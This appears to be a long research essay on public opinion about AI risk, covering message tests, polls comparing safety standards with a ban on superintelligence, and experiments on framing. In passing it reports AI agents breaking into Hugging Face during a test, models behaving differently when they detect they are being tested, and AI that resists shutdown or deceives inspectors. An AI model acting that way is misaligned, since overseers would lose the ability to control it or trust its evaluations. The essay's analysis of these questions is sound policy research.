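| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best, because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
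| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences. But each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's score. People disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the mental health theme would have scored about average.

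The test recorded people's own guesses about which messages work on them, and it measured neither persuasion nor action. Nobody answered questions about AI both before and after reading, there was no control group, and nobody signed anything. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the task in one place as choosing the most compelling message and in another as identifying what would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Such guesses were unreliable in the AI Impacts survey, where readers rated a text about music production as one of the most compelling arguments for AI risk.

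The scores are also relative, and averages can hide a committed minority. Suppose 30% of people rate a message about jobs best and 10% rate a message about extinction best. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second would sign a petition, the jobs message would collect three signatures per hundred people and the extinction message five. The focus groups that accompanied the test suggest that a jobs message could indeed be popular but move few people to act. Participants cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

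A message can also do badly even when the policy it promotes is popular. In the same month as the test, Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

Everyday harms have less of an advantage when people rate each issue separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. "Human control" is a much milder phrase than "extinction", which may be why it does better. Campaigners could perhaps make much the same case by talking about control instead of extinction.

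*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports ratings that are less favorable to campaigners against superintelligence. Of 16 concerns, job losses ranked fourth, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI 15th. However, the scores from fourth to 15th were close together, and the list had no item about harm to children.

### Whether the psychology holds up

The evidence for terror management theory is shaky. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which writing about their own death made Americans more favorable to an author who praised the United States over one who criticized it. The labs tested about 1,550 participants and found no such effect, even when the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory objected that many of the labs had tested too few people. The theory could still be right, but it is too uncertain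 to plan a campaign around.

Even if the theory is right, people would defend the worldview they already have, so someone who distrusts technology companies might oppose AI more strongly. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found that such messages usually change attitudes and behavior in the intended direction, especially when they tell people what they can do about the danger.

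The message test doesn't fit the theory well either. Harm to children and weapons of mass destruction both did better than extinction, although both themes also raise the subject of death. When focus groups discussed harm to children, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is much better established, but it can't explain why jobs did better than extinction, because someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should underestimate future job losses too. Correcting this error may also do little to change opinion. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports an experiment in which 2,440 US adults read forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but did not meaningfully change their support for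 retraining programs or a universal basic income. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers, Menon and Zhang, did not vary how credible the forecasters were, so a more trusted source might have had more effect.

The self-reference effect is about memory, and people don't seem to worry about AI mainly for their own sake. In Travis M.'s study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

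A simpler explanation for extinction's low score is that most people think it unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than immediate harms, and less likely to, although they expected the impacts of both to be about equally large. Better evidence of the danger should help campaigners if people reject the message because it sounds improbable, but it may only make people more defensive if they reject it because death frightens them.

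### Five countries and five audiences

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. They add that in various polls, including this one, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. So the foundation's survey, unlike its message test, shows no clear lead for everyday harms over loss of control.

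People with lower incomes were more worried about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, which would explain why they can resent it even though it ranks low on lists of important problems. Futurion (2026) found that people in Sweden were more negative about AI's impact than people in the five countries, and were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment.

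To find promising audiences, the Seismic Foundation asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used an algorithm to sort them into 20 groups. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies five of these groups as close to political action: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

The 2025 paper recommends two of these groups. Tech-Positive Urbanites mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and are twice as likely as the average person to think AI could soon do almost all their work. World Guardians, apparently a new name for the Globalist Guardians, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. Of the World Guardians, 60% think AI is regulated too little, the highest share of any group.

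The foundation chose these groups partly because they were worried and politically active, so those traits are not findings. It also did not test whether any message moves them more than it moves other people. The World Guardians fit poorly with the theory that people need a personal link to a danger. They think their own jobs are fairly safe, but are almost twice as likely as the average person to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

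### Chatbot-related suicides as evidence

Three deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots received wide coverage: a Belgian man in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida in 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine of California in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped each time. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low apart from a small peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news.

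That coincidence is suggestive, but it happened only once, and the first two deaths produced no similar rise in searches for regulation. People who search for "AI suicide" may be curious or looking for help, and people worried about extinction may search for other terms. The data also end in September 2025, a year before insiders' warnings about extinction became major news.

Polls show no large effect of the deaths on general opinion about AI. In July 2025, the Seismic Foundation predicted that a single scandal involving AI and children, elections or relationships could trigger a sharp swing in public opinion. The news about Raine came the next month. But Pew Research Center's measure of general concern about AI and YouGov's measure of concern about extinction were each only two points higher in 2026 than in mid-2025. The deaths may have changed what people think about children and chatbots,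 but neither question measures that.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry, conversely, that talk of extinction makes people care less about what AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi designed their headline experiments to test this. In the first, people who read about catastrophic risk also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and could be due to chance. The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop.

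*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites this result to support the claim in its title, which seems about right for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show whether governments and funders neglect present harms, because institutions have limited money and time even if readers can worry about several things at once.

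Campaigners who begin with everyday harms need concern about jobs or children to spread to superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about catastrophic risks and another read headlines about immediate harms, but their article discusses only the effects of the catastrophe headlines. In their study, answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters, which suggests that people don't treat them as one issue. However, *Understanding support for AI regulation* found that among Europeans who see AI mainly as a risk, concerns about different topics are tightly connected. These connections may come from a general dislike of AI, in which case making someone more worried about jobs would not necessarily make them more worried about extinction.

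### Different harms may lead to different laws

People angry about a harm usually want a law against that harm. After the chatbot-related suicides, California passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors to take breaks. On the day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such chatbots. Neither bill would have slowed work on superintelligence.

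The threshold model shows why harms to jobs and to children might affect support for a ban differently. In the starting case, standards had a net benefit of 12 and a ban on superintelligence had one of 6. In the next case, the person also cares about one everyday harm, which counts as a loss of 10.

| Added harm | Share removed by standards | Share removed by a ban | Net benefit of standards | Net benefit of a ban |
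|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12 | 6 |
| Today's chatbots hurt children | 70% | 0% | 12 + 7 = 19 | 6 |
| Superintelligence takes most jobs | 10% | 80% | 12 + 1 = 13 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

A ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots in place, so concern about children gives people even more reason to prefer standards to a ban. Concern about jobs can lead the same people to prefer a ban without changing their estimate of extinction risk, but only if they expect the job losses to come from systems the ban would stop. Someone who has already lost work to an existing model gains little from a ban on future ones.

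Harm to children could indirectly increase support for a ban. If people conclude that companies ignore safety rules, they may also lose faith in standards for superintelligence. But people often prefer standards to a ban even when the harm is local. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that US voters' support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered standards as an alternative.

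People can worry about losing jobs to AI without being hostile to it. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that young adults are more likely than older ones to worry that AI will replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think it will create economic gains for everyone. People who join a campaign to save their jobs might leave it if they thought halting AI development would cause a recession.

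Trippenbach and colleagues reply that pressure over one harm can produce rules that cover many. Environmental policy grew out of separate complaints about air, wildlife and energy. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could likewise lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that reforms could stop at age limits or parental controls, and that campaigners would have to push deliberately for more.

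Their reply is plausible, but it is mainly an argument for mandatory standards, since every measure they list lets development continue. Audits and whistleblowers might reveal evidence that later persuades people to support a ban, but they might also reassure people that one is unnecessary.

### What experiments on job loss have found

Several experiments have tested what people want from government after they think about AI and work. Besides Menon and Zhang's, these include the experiments in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh) and *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The table also includes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues that Battiston and colleagues summarize.

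| Experiment | What people saw or did | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues, US, Germany and Italy | Read a politician's warning about lost jobs | More demand for government intervention |
| Anelli and colleagues | Watched AI do the main task of their own occupation | More support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for redistribution |
| Golin and Rauh, US | Learned the risk of job loss in their occupation | Changed views on taxes and government handouts |
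| Haslberger and colleagues, UK | Used generative AI | More support for progressive social policy, and a better opinion of AI |

The study by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to testing every step from worry to political pressure. In late 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician, or nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

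The warning about jobs did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% did so on the website. Support for regulation rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the increase was not specific to the warning. A couple of months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants found no remaining effect on policy views.

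These results support the objection that everyday harms lead to laws other than a ban, although Anelli and colleagues found that people who watched AI do their own work wanted to restrict the technology more than they wanted compensation. A vivid demonstration may therefore help campaigners more than a general warning about unemployment. But an automation tax is far less restrictive than a ban, and participants in that experiment did not have to choose between the two.

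Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read about job losses, a child harmed by a chatbot, an argument about extinction, or nothing. They would then ask everyone about child-safety rules, help for workers, mandatory standards and a ban on superintelligence, and ask again a month later. With as many participants as Battiston and colleagues had, the study could reliably detect a difference of about four points between groups. Two more groups could read about both jobs and extinction, in opposite orders, to test Engagious' advice to start with present harms and finish with future ones.

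## Why concern leads to support for rules more often than for a ban

In June 2026, likely voters in the United States preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The same voters preferred mandatory standards to that ban by 66% to 21%. Most Americans will support a ban if the alternative is no regulation, but only about a fifth to a third choose a ban when rules are an option. Evidence that rules would fail might increase support for a ban more than further evidence of danger would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

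### Three answers from the same voters

Both results appear in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans about advanced AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, asking them to choose between two approaches at a time. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results by party and the full wording, in which mandatory standards are called "regulatory guardrails".

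| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

The remaining voters in each case were not sure. In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build smarter-than-human systems "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed.

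A made-up electorate of 100 voters, all with consistent views, gives almost the same answers as these, even though the answers can look as if people wanted a ban, then rejected it, then wanted it again.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
| 20 | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| 15 | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
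| 5 | No regulation | Standards | Ban |
| 15 | Not sure | Not sure | Not sure |

Here the ban beats no regulation by 65 to 20 but loses to standards by the same margin, while standards beat no regulation by 80 to 5. The 45 voters in the first row decide both of the ban's contests. A ban is their second choice, so they support it over no regulation but prefer standards when those are available.

If every respondent in the real survey saw both pairings, as the questionnaire indicates, at least 29% of voters chose the ban over no regulation and also chose standards over the ban. The shares who made each choice, 63% and 66%, add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have made both.

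The statement that 82% accepted describes what companies should do, but not who would stop them or what the penalty would be. A voter could agree with it and want a ban, want a regulator to check each system, or just hope that companies comply on their own. At least 48% of voters agreed with the statement and also preferred standards to a ban. Some of the 82% may have agreed only out of habit, which seems to add about ten points in other AI polls, but that would still leave a large majority. Similarly, the eight in ten adults in the Associated Press-NORC Center's poll who want the government to keep AI under human control can disagree about how to do that.

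### What the two options promised

Under the standards option, companies would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including AI "evading human control". Anyone who took this wording at face value would have assumed that the guardrails worked. In the threshold model, *s* (the share of the risk that standards remove) would then be about as high as *b* (the share that a ban removes). If both are 90%, a ban offers no extra protection, and even someone certain that AI will otherwise cause a catastrophe should choose the less restrictive policy. The question therefore measures how people choose between a ban and rules that succeed, and provides little evidence of how they would choose if the rules might fail.

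The wording of the ban also matters. It would have made more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being", until research proved them safe. Some of the 21% might not support a permanent ban on superintelligence like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. But the ban in the question covered every system more powerful than today's, including next year's ordinary chatbot, so a voter who wanted to outlaw only superintelligence might reasonably have picked standards instead. These two features affect the result in opposite ways, and we can't tell from the survey which has the larger effect.

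The three pairings in the table mentioned no drawbacks to either option. Voters did not read that a ban might delay medical advances or let China take the lead, or that standards might be impossible to enforce. The AI Policy Institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation with the counterargument attached, and several other items do mention red tape or slower innovation. Voters also answered these three questions after 15 others about AI, including several on safety reviews and tests, which may have made standards seem like the natural answer.

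The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right for most of the ban's supporters. Standards did better than the ban against the unregulated alternative, and it would be odd for people who mainly wanted prohibition to drop it so readily. At most about a third of the ban's supporters stayed with it, though that is still up to a fifth of the electorate, which is a lot of people.

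### The same pattern with data centers

The survey also asked voters about new data centers in their own community. Support for banning them fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data center with no AI-specific rules to one whose AI systems were subject to guardrails. The ban option had the same wording both times, so the 19-point drop comes from the change in the alternative.

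The ban on more powerful AI lost 42 points in the equivalent comparison. One likely reason for the difference is that the guardrails in the data center question covered AI safety and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills, water or noise. People who objected to the building itself had little reason to accept those guardrails. Bans may therefore keep more support when the proposed rules don't address people's objections. Democrats split 44% to 44% between a local ban and a regulated data center, while Republicans preferred the regulated data center by 54% to 29%.

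The choice of alternatives in a poll can also make regulation look more popular than it is. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that a majority supports a data center with guardrails, and that majorities in both parties would accept one. But the only other choice in that question was a data center with no rules. When voters could also choose a ban, 47% chose the regulated data center, which was more than chose the ban but not a majority.

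### How other pollsters asked

Other polls on banning advanced AI differ in who paid for them, what they proposed and whether they offered a milder option. Most of the sponsors want AI regulated or banned. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, published the 2025 survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. In February 2026 the institute tested a sentence close to its own 2025 statement on 1,004 likely voters (*AI Principles*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a newer Bryson Gillette survey, from late September.

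Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward digital minds, asked about several bans in 2023. Of these sponsors, only CBS News has no obvious stake in the results.

| Poll | What it proposed | Rival policy offered | Result |
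|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Ban AI that is generally capable and smarter than humans | None | 63% support |
| Bryson Gillette, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Develop it once it is safe and controllable, or sooner | 30% never, 34% once safe |
| Future of Life Institute, Feb. 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None | 69% agree, 24% not sure |
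| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% choose the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory standards | 21% choose the ban |
| Common Dreams, Sept. 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | None | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News, Sept. 2026 | Stop AI development | Slow it down | Slow it, not stop it |
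| Mousicos, Sept. 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | None | 58% oppose |

When people judge a prohibition without being offered a milder policy, between 58% and 69% support it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute also found 63%. Differences in wording could hide a real trend, but there is no sign that years of progress in AI, or the alarming news of 2026, led many more people to support a ban.

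The 30% who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI are the best evidence of public support for a permanent ban. Another 34% set a condition, which a strict enough approval system might meet. Many people distinguish between systems. For "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals instead of far surpassing them, 17% said "never". Part of the 13-point difference may come from the survey's wording, because respondents first read that critics warn of "significant" risks from expert-level AI and "extreme" risks from superhuman AI.

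The 68% support in the Data for Progress poll was for two policies combined. Someone who wanted a pause until a regulator was ready, but had doubts about a permanent ban, had to accept or reject both. The 63% of Republicans who supported the package may have liked the pause more than the ban. Mousicos' 58% measures opposition to a company's project, and people can oppose a project without wanting to make it a crime.

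### Why approving of a ban is easy

People who rate policies one at a time can approve of policies that conflict, and most seem to approve of nearly anything that sounds like oversight. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the rules were meant to govern. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people chose safety over innovation, but when they rated proposals separately, even those that put innovation first averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

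Results can also depend on whether a question asks people if they support a policy or if they oppose it. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. Those figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of answers depended on the wording. A ban with 63% support could plausibly have had somewhat less if the question had asked about opposition.

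The Sentience Institute's respondents also supported global bans on robot-human hybrids (72%), AI-enhanced humans (71%), and sentience in AI (70%). All three bans had more support than the one on smarter-than-human AI (63%), although hardly anyone argues that hybrids could wipe out humanity. The Sentience Institute suggests that these answers may reflect a general sense that advanced AI is risky, or a preference for keeping things as they are. If so, the 63% is weak evidence that people fear superintelligence in particular.

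They didn't draw much of a line between a ban and a pause, either. A six-month pause had 69% support, only six points more than a ban. A ban is a far more drastic policy, and people who had weighed what each would cost would probably have been further apart on them. (The 69% is itself well above the 51% that Rethink Priorities found for a pause the same year, using a question that it tried to word more neutrally.)

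How strongly people agree is more revealing. The February 2026 survey asked the same voters to rate a list of principles on the same scale, so differences between the answers can't come from the sample or the format.

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly | 69% | 14% | 14% |
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 67% | 16% | 14% |
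| Nobody may design AI to copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 62% | 14% | 18% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 45% | 24% | 24% |

Voters were much surer that humans should stay in control than that superintelligence should be prohibited to ensure this. The share who strongly agreed was more than 20 points lower for the prohibition, but only 9% disagreed with it, so most of those voters became lukewarm or unsure, not opposed. The third principle is also a fairly sweeping prohibition, and like the Sanders-Casar bill, it would outlaw AI with certain abilities. Campaigners might get firmer support by naming the abilities they want to forbid than by asking for a ban on superintelligence, a word many voters have probably never used. But the third principle combines self-improvement, which AI companies actively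 pursue, with control of weapons of mass destruction, which almost nobody would defend, so it may be popular because it mentions the weapons.

### Strict rules that come close to a ban

Some of the rules people prefer would forbid a great deal. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% of voters chose mandatory standards from four approaches that ranged from a pause on the whole technology to free development. Those standards would allow a new model onto the market only after a government board certified that the company had dealt with extreme risks. If no company could satisfy the board, the standards would be very like a ban. The other three options, including the pause, drew at most 20% combined, close to the 21% who held out for a ban in June.

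Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. In the June survey, 68% of voters preferred a formal review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", while 20% preferred lighter oversight that steps in mainly after something goes wrong.

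Under rules like these, the government would forbid each system until its developer had shown that it was safe. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as in the 2025 statement. But drug-style review applies before a company releases a product, while a ban applies before anyone builds it. A failed drug stays in the laboratory, but an AI system capable of escaping might not, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Most people who choose release rules over a ban have probably never had a reason to consider this, so their choice may be weak evidence of what they would want if they had.

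### How well fear predicts support for a ban

People who see AI as more dangerous are more likely to support a ban, and the relationship is strong for survey data. In an analysis by Bullock and colleagues, which used the same 2023 survey as the Sentience Institute, each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with a 0.59 standard deviation increase in support for banning advanced AI.

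If the whole relationship were causal, a message that raised perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation would raise support for a ban by about 0.12 standard deviations. That would move support from 63% to about 67%, a respectable result for a single message, but this estimate is probably too optimistic.

One problem is that another attitude, such as dislike of new technology, could produce both concern about AI and support for a ban. Suppose that 50 of 100 people dislike new technology. Of those 50, 40 think AI is risky and 80% support a ban. Of the other 50, 20 think AI is risky and 40% support a ban. Within each group, support for a ban is the same whether or not people think AI is risky. Across all 100 people, however, 67% of those who think AI is risky support a ban, compared with 50% of those who don't. In this example, persuading someone that AI is risky would not change their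 view of a ban. Bullock and colleagues could adjust for the traits they measured, such as trust in AI, but not for every attitude that might affect both concern and support.

Differences between people are also a poor guide to how one person's views will change. Someone who has distrusted AI for years has had time to decide what to do about it, unlike someone who became more worried this afternoon. In the 27-country climate experiment, a message that slightly increased worry had no detectable effect on support for public action, although worried people generally support climate policies more.

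Finally, Bullock and colleagues measured support for a ban by itself, so their results don't show whether people would choose it over other policies. Perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down almost as strongly as support for a ban, so fear seems to increase support for several policies at once. Party differences in the June survey offer a rough check on which policy concerned people prefer. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans (61% against 52% were more concerned than excited about AI), and more of them chose the ban over standards (26% against 18%). Greater concern therefore seems to go with a somewhat greater preference for a ban, though 64% of Democrats still chose standards.

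People who know a lot about AI can likewise be alarmed by it and still put rules first. In the 2025 survey, people who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's test of knowledge about AI's abilities were the most worried about extinction. Their three most popular policies were regulation like that for medicines, slow and heavily regulated development, and regulation like that for software. Among the lowest scorers, who worried least, an immediate pause came second. High scorers may have supported every policy more, so these rankings don't show that they supported a pause less.

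### Whether the current rules seem good enough

If people choose rules because they expect rules to work, their opinion of existing rules should influence that choice. The German survey behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* gives that idea limited support. In June 2023, interviewers asked 1,506 people by phone whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's AI regulation was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. People's views of the EU regulation strongly predicted whether they supported legal requirements, as did their political alignment.

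Part of this connection is almost true by definition, because a person who finds the regulation too strict is unlikely to be enthusiastic about legal requirements. The regulation was still a proposal in June 2023, so nobody could have judged it by its results. The interviewers asked only whether there should be legal requirements, so people who thought the rules too weak could not say whether they wanted stronger rules or a ban.

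That distinction explains why dissatisfaction in the United States has not led a majority to prefer a ban to standards. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A person who thinks there are too few rules will naturally ask for more. They would prefer a ban only if they thought more rules wouldn't be enough.

There are some signs of deeper doubt about regulation. In Verasight's July survey, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. But the obvious remedy is to have someone else write the rules. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that people trusted the government less than AI companies, engineers or the technology itself, yet most of the same people supported bans that the government would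 have to enforce. They may have thought a ban would be easier to enforce than standards, but it seems more likely that they had not thought about enforcement, since the survey gave them so little information.

### When people hear both sides first

Most of these polls ask about a subject that respondents may not have considered before. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to fix this by giving people a briefing, then arguments for and against, before asking them to decide. Experts from each side of the debate check the material. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults that included one actual ban, an international treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire on targets without human control.

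Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies who ignored such limits could gain the upper hand. The arguments in favor convinced 74% to 81%. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work toward the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with almost no difference between Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). At least 38% of respondents must have found the strongest opposing argument convincing and favored the treaty anyway. Evidently, most people can still support a ban after hearing a fair account of the case against it.

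Support for the prohibition had been higher in March 2024, at 81%. If the earlier survey was about the same size, sampling error alone would not usually produce a seven-point fall. Over the same period, support for the domestic rules in the survey, such as government tests and audits of AI that makes decisions about people's lives, changed by four points at most. Support for the prohibition therefore fell more than support for the rules, for reasons that aren't clear from the surveys. The prohibition was still nearly as popular, with 74% support compared with 79% for the tests and 78% for the audits.

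Support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons doesn't show that a well-informed public would also support a ban on superintelligence, because the treaty is easier to support in several ways. Most people would lose little if autonomous weapons were banned, since these weapons don't cure diseases or help with paperwork. A treaty is also meant to bind other countries, which partly addresses the worry about falling behind. And respondents weren't offered an alternative to the treaty. Many might have preferred a rule that a human must approve every strike, as they preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI. The surveys also didn't measure opinion before respondents heard the arguments, so they can't show whether hearing both sides made people more or less favorable.

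### What would show that standards are not enough

The 82% who want no smarter-than-human AI until its makers can control it already accept much of the case for a ban, since their condition implies that nobody should build it if no developer can demonstrate control. To support a ban, they would also have to believe that standards, unlike a prohibition, would let someone build it anyway. Several kinds of evidence could persuade them of this, but most of them also suggest a remedy short of a ban.

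| Evidence | What it shows about standards | Remedy short of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| A company falsifies its safety tests | Companies can't be left to test themselves | Independent tests and heavier penalties |
| A regulator approves a system under pressure from the industry | The regulator is weak | A more independent regulator |
| A system does serious damage before release | Rules that apply at release come too late | Rules for training and internal testing |
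| A system passes every independent test and then does serious damage | The tests can't detect the danger | Better tests, if anyone can design them |

The last kind is the strongest evidence for a ban, because a failed rule usually leads to a stricter one, as it did after Three Mile Island. People who hear that a company cheated will probably ask for inspectors. If the inspectors did their job and the system deceived them, there is less to ask for short of a ban. But this is also the most dangerous kind of evidence to wait for. Until such a case occurs, campaigners have to rely on laboratory demonstrations of models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on experts who say that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

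No one seems to have tested whether any of this evidence would lead lay people to prefer a ban. The AI Policy Institute did not ask voters what they would choose if the guardrails failed. The German study comes closest, but it measured opinions about a draft law at only one point in time.

A first test could be cheap, because it would change only one sentence. Half the respondents would read the AI Policy Institute's description of standards unchanged. The other half would read that companies would have to try to stop AI from evading human control, and that experts disagree about whether anyone knows how to do this. With about 1,100 people in each half, researchers could reliably detect a rise in support for the ban from 21% to 26%.

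A larger version could also give half of each group a report of a dangerous AI incident. If the threshold model is roughly right, the report should barely affect people who assume that standards work, and should push more of the others toward a ban. If it changed neither group's views, their preference for standards would have to come from something else, most likely what they think would be lost under a ban. Some respondents should therefore also read about the medicines and jobs that a ban might delay. The original wording left those out too, and a test that mentioned only the weaknesses of standards would overstate support for a ban.

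## Whether support survives opposition and turns into political pressure

In early summer 2026, 27% of US voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Few members of Congress need to fear losing an election over an issue that so few voters prioritize. Support for a ban also hasn't yet faced a long opposition campaign, and experiments on other subjects suggest that opponents can cancel much of a warning's effect. Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans, which could make AI matter more in elections but a federal ban harder to pass.

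### When people hear the other side

Most experiments on AI messages show people one side of the argument. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have tested what happens when people hear competing frames. A frame emphasizes one aspect of an issue, so an extremist rally can be presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they found that competition changed the influence of frames but did not remove it, and that the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it.

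In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages canceled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had faded.

Suppose a warning about AI raises support for a ban by 6 points, a reply lowers it by 6, and 40% of any effect survives for a month. If people hear both on the same day, support doesn't change. If they hear the reply a month after the warning, support falls to 3.6 points below where it started, because only 2.4 points of the warning's effect remain. If the order is reversed, support rises to 3.6 points above where it started. A company that saves its advertising for the week before a vote could therefore beat campaigners who made an equally persuasive case a month earlier.

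People who had thought carefully about the first message were an exception. Their opinions stayed stable, and they gave more weight to what they had heard first. This gives campaigners a reason to prefer long conversations to advertisements, though even conversations with AI about British politics lost most of their effect within months.

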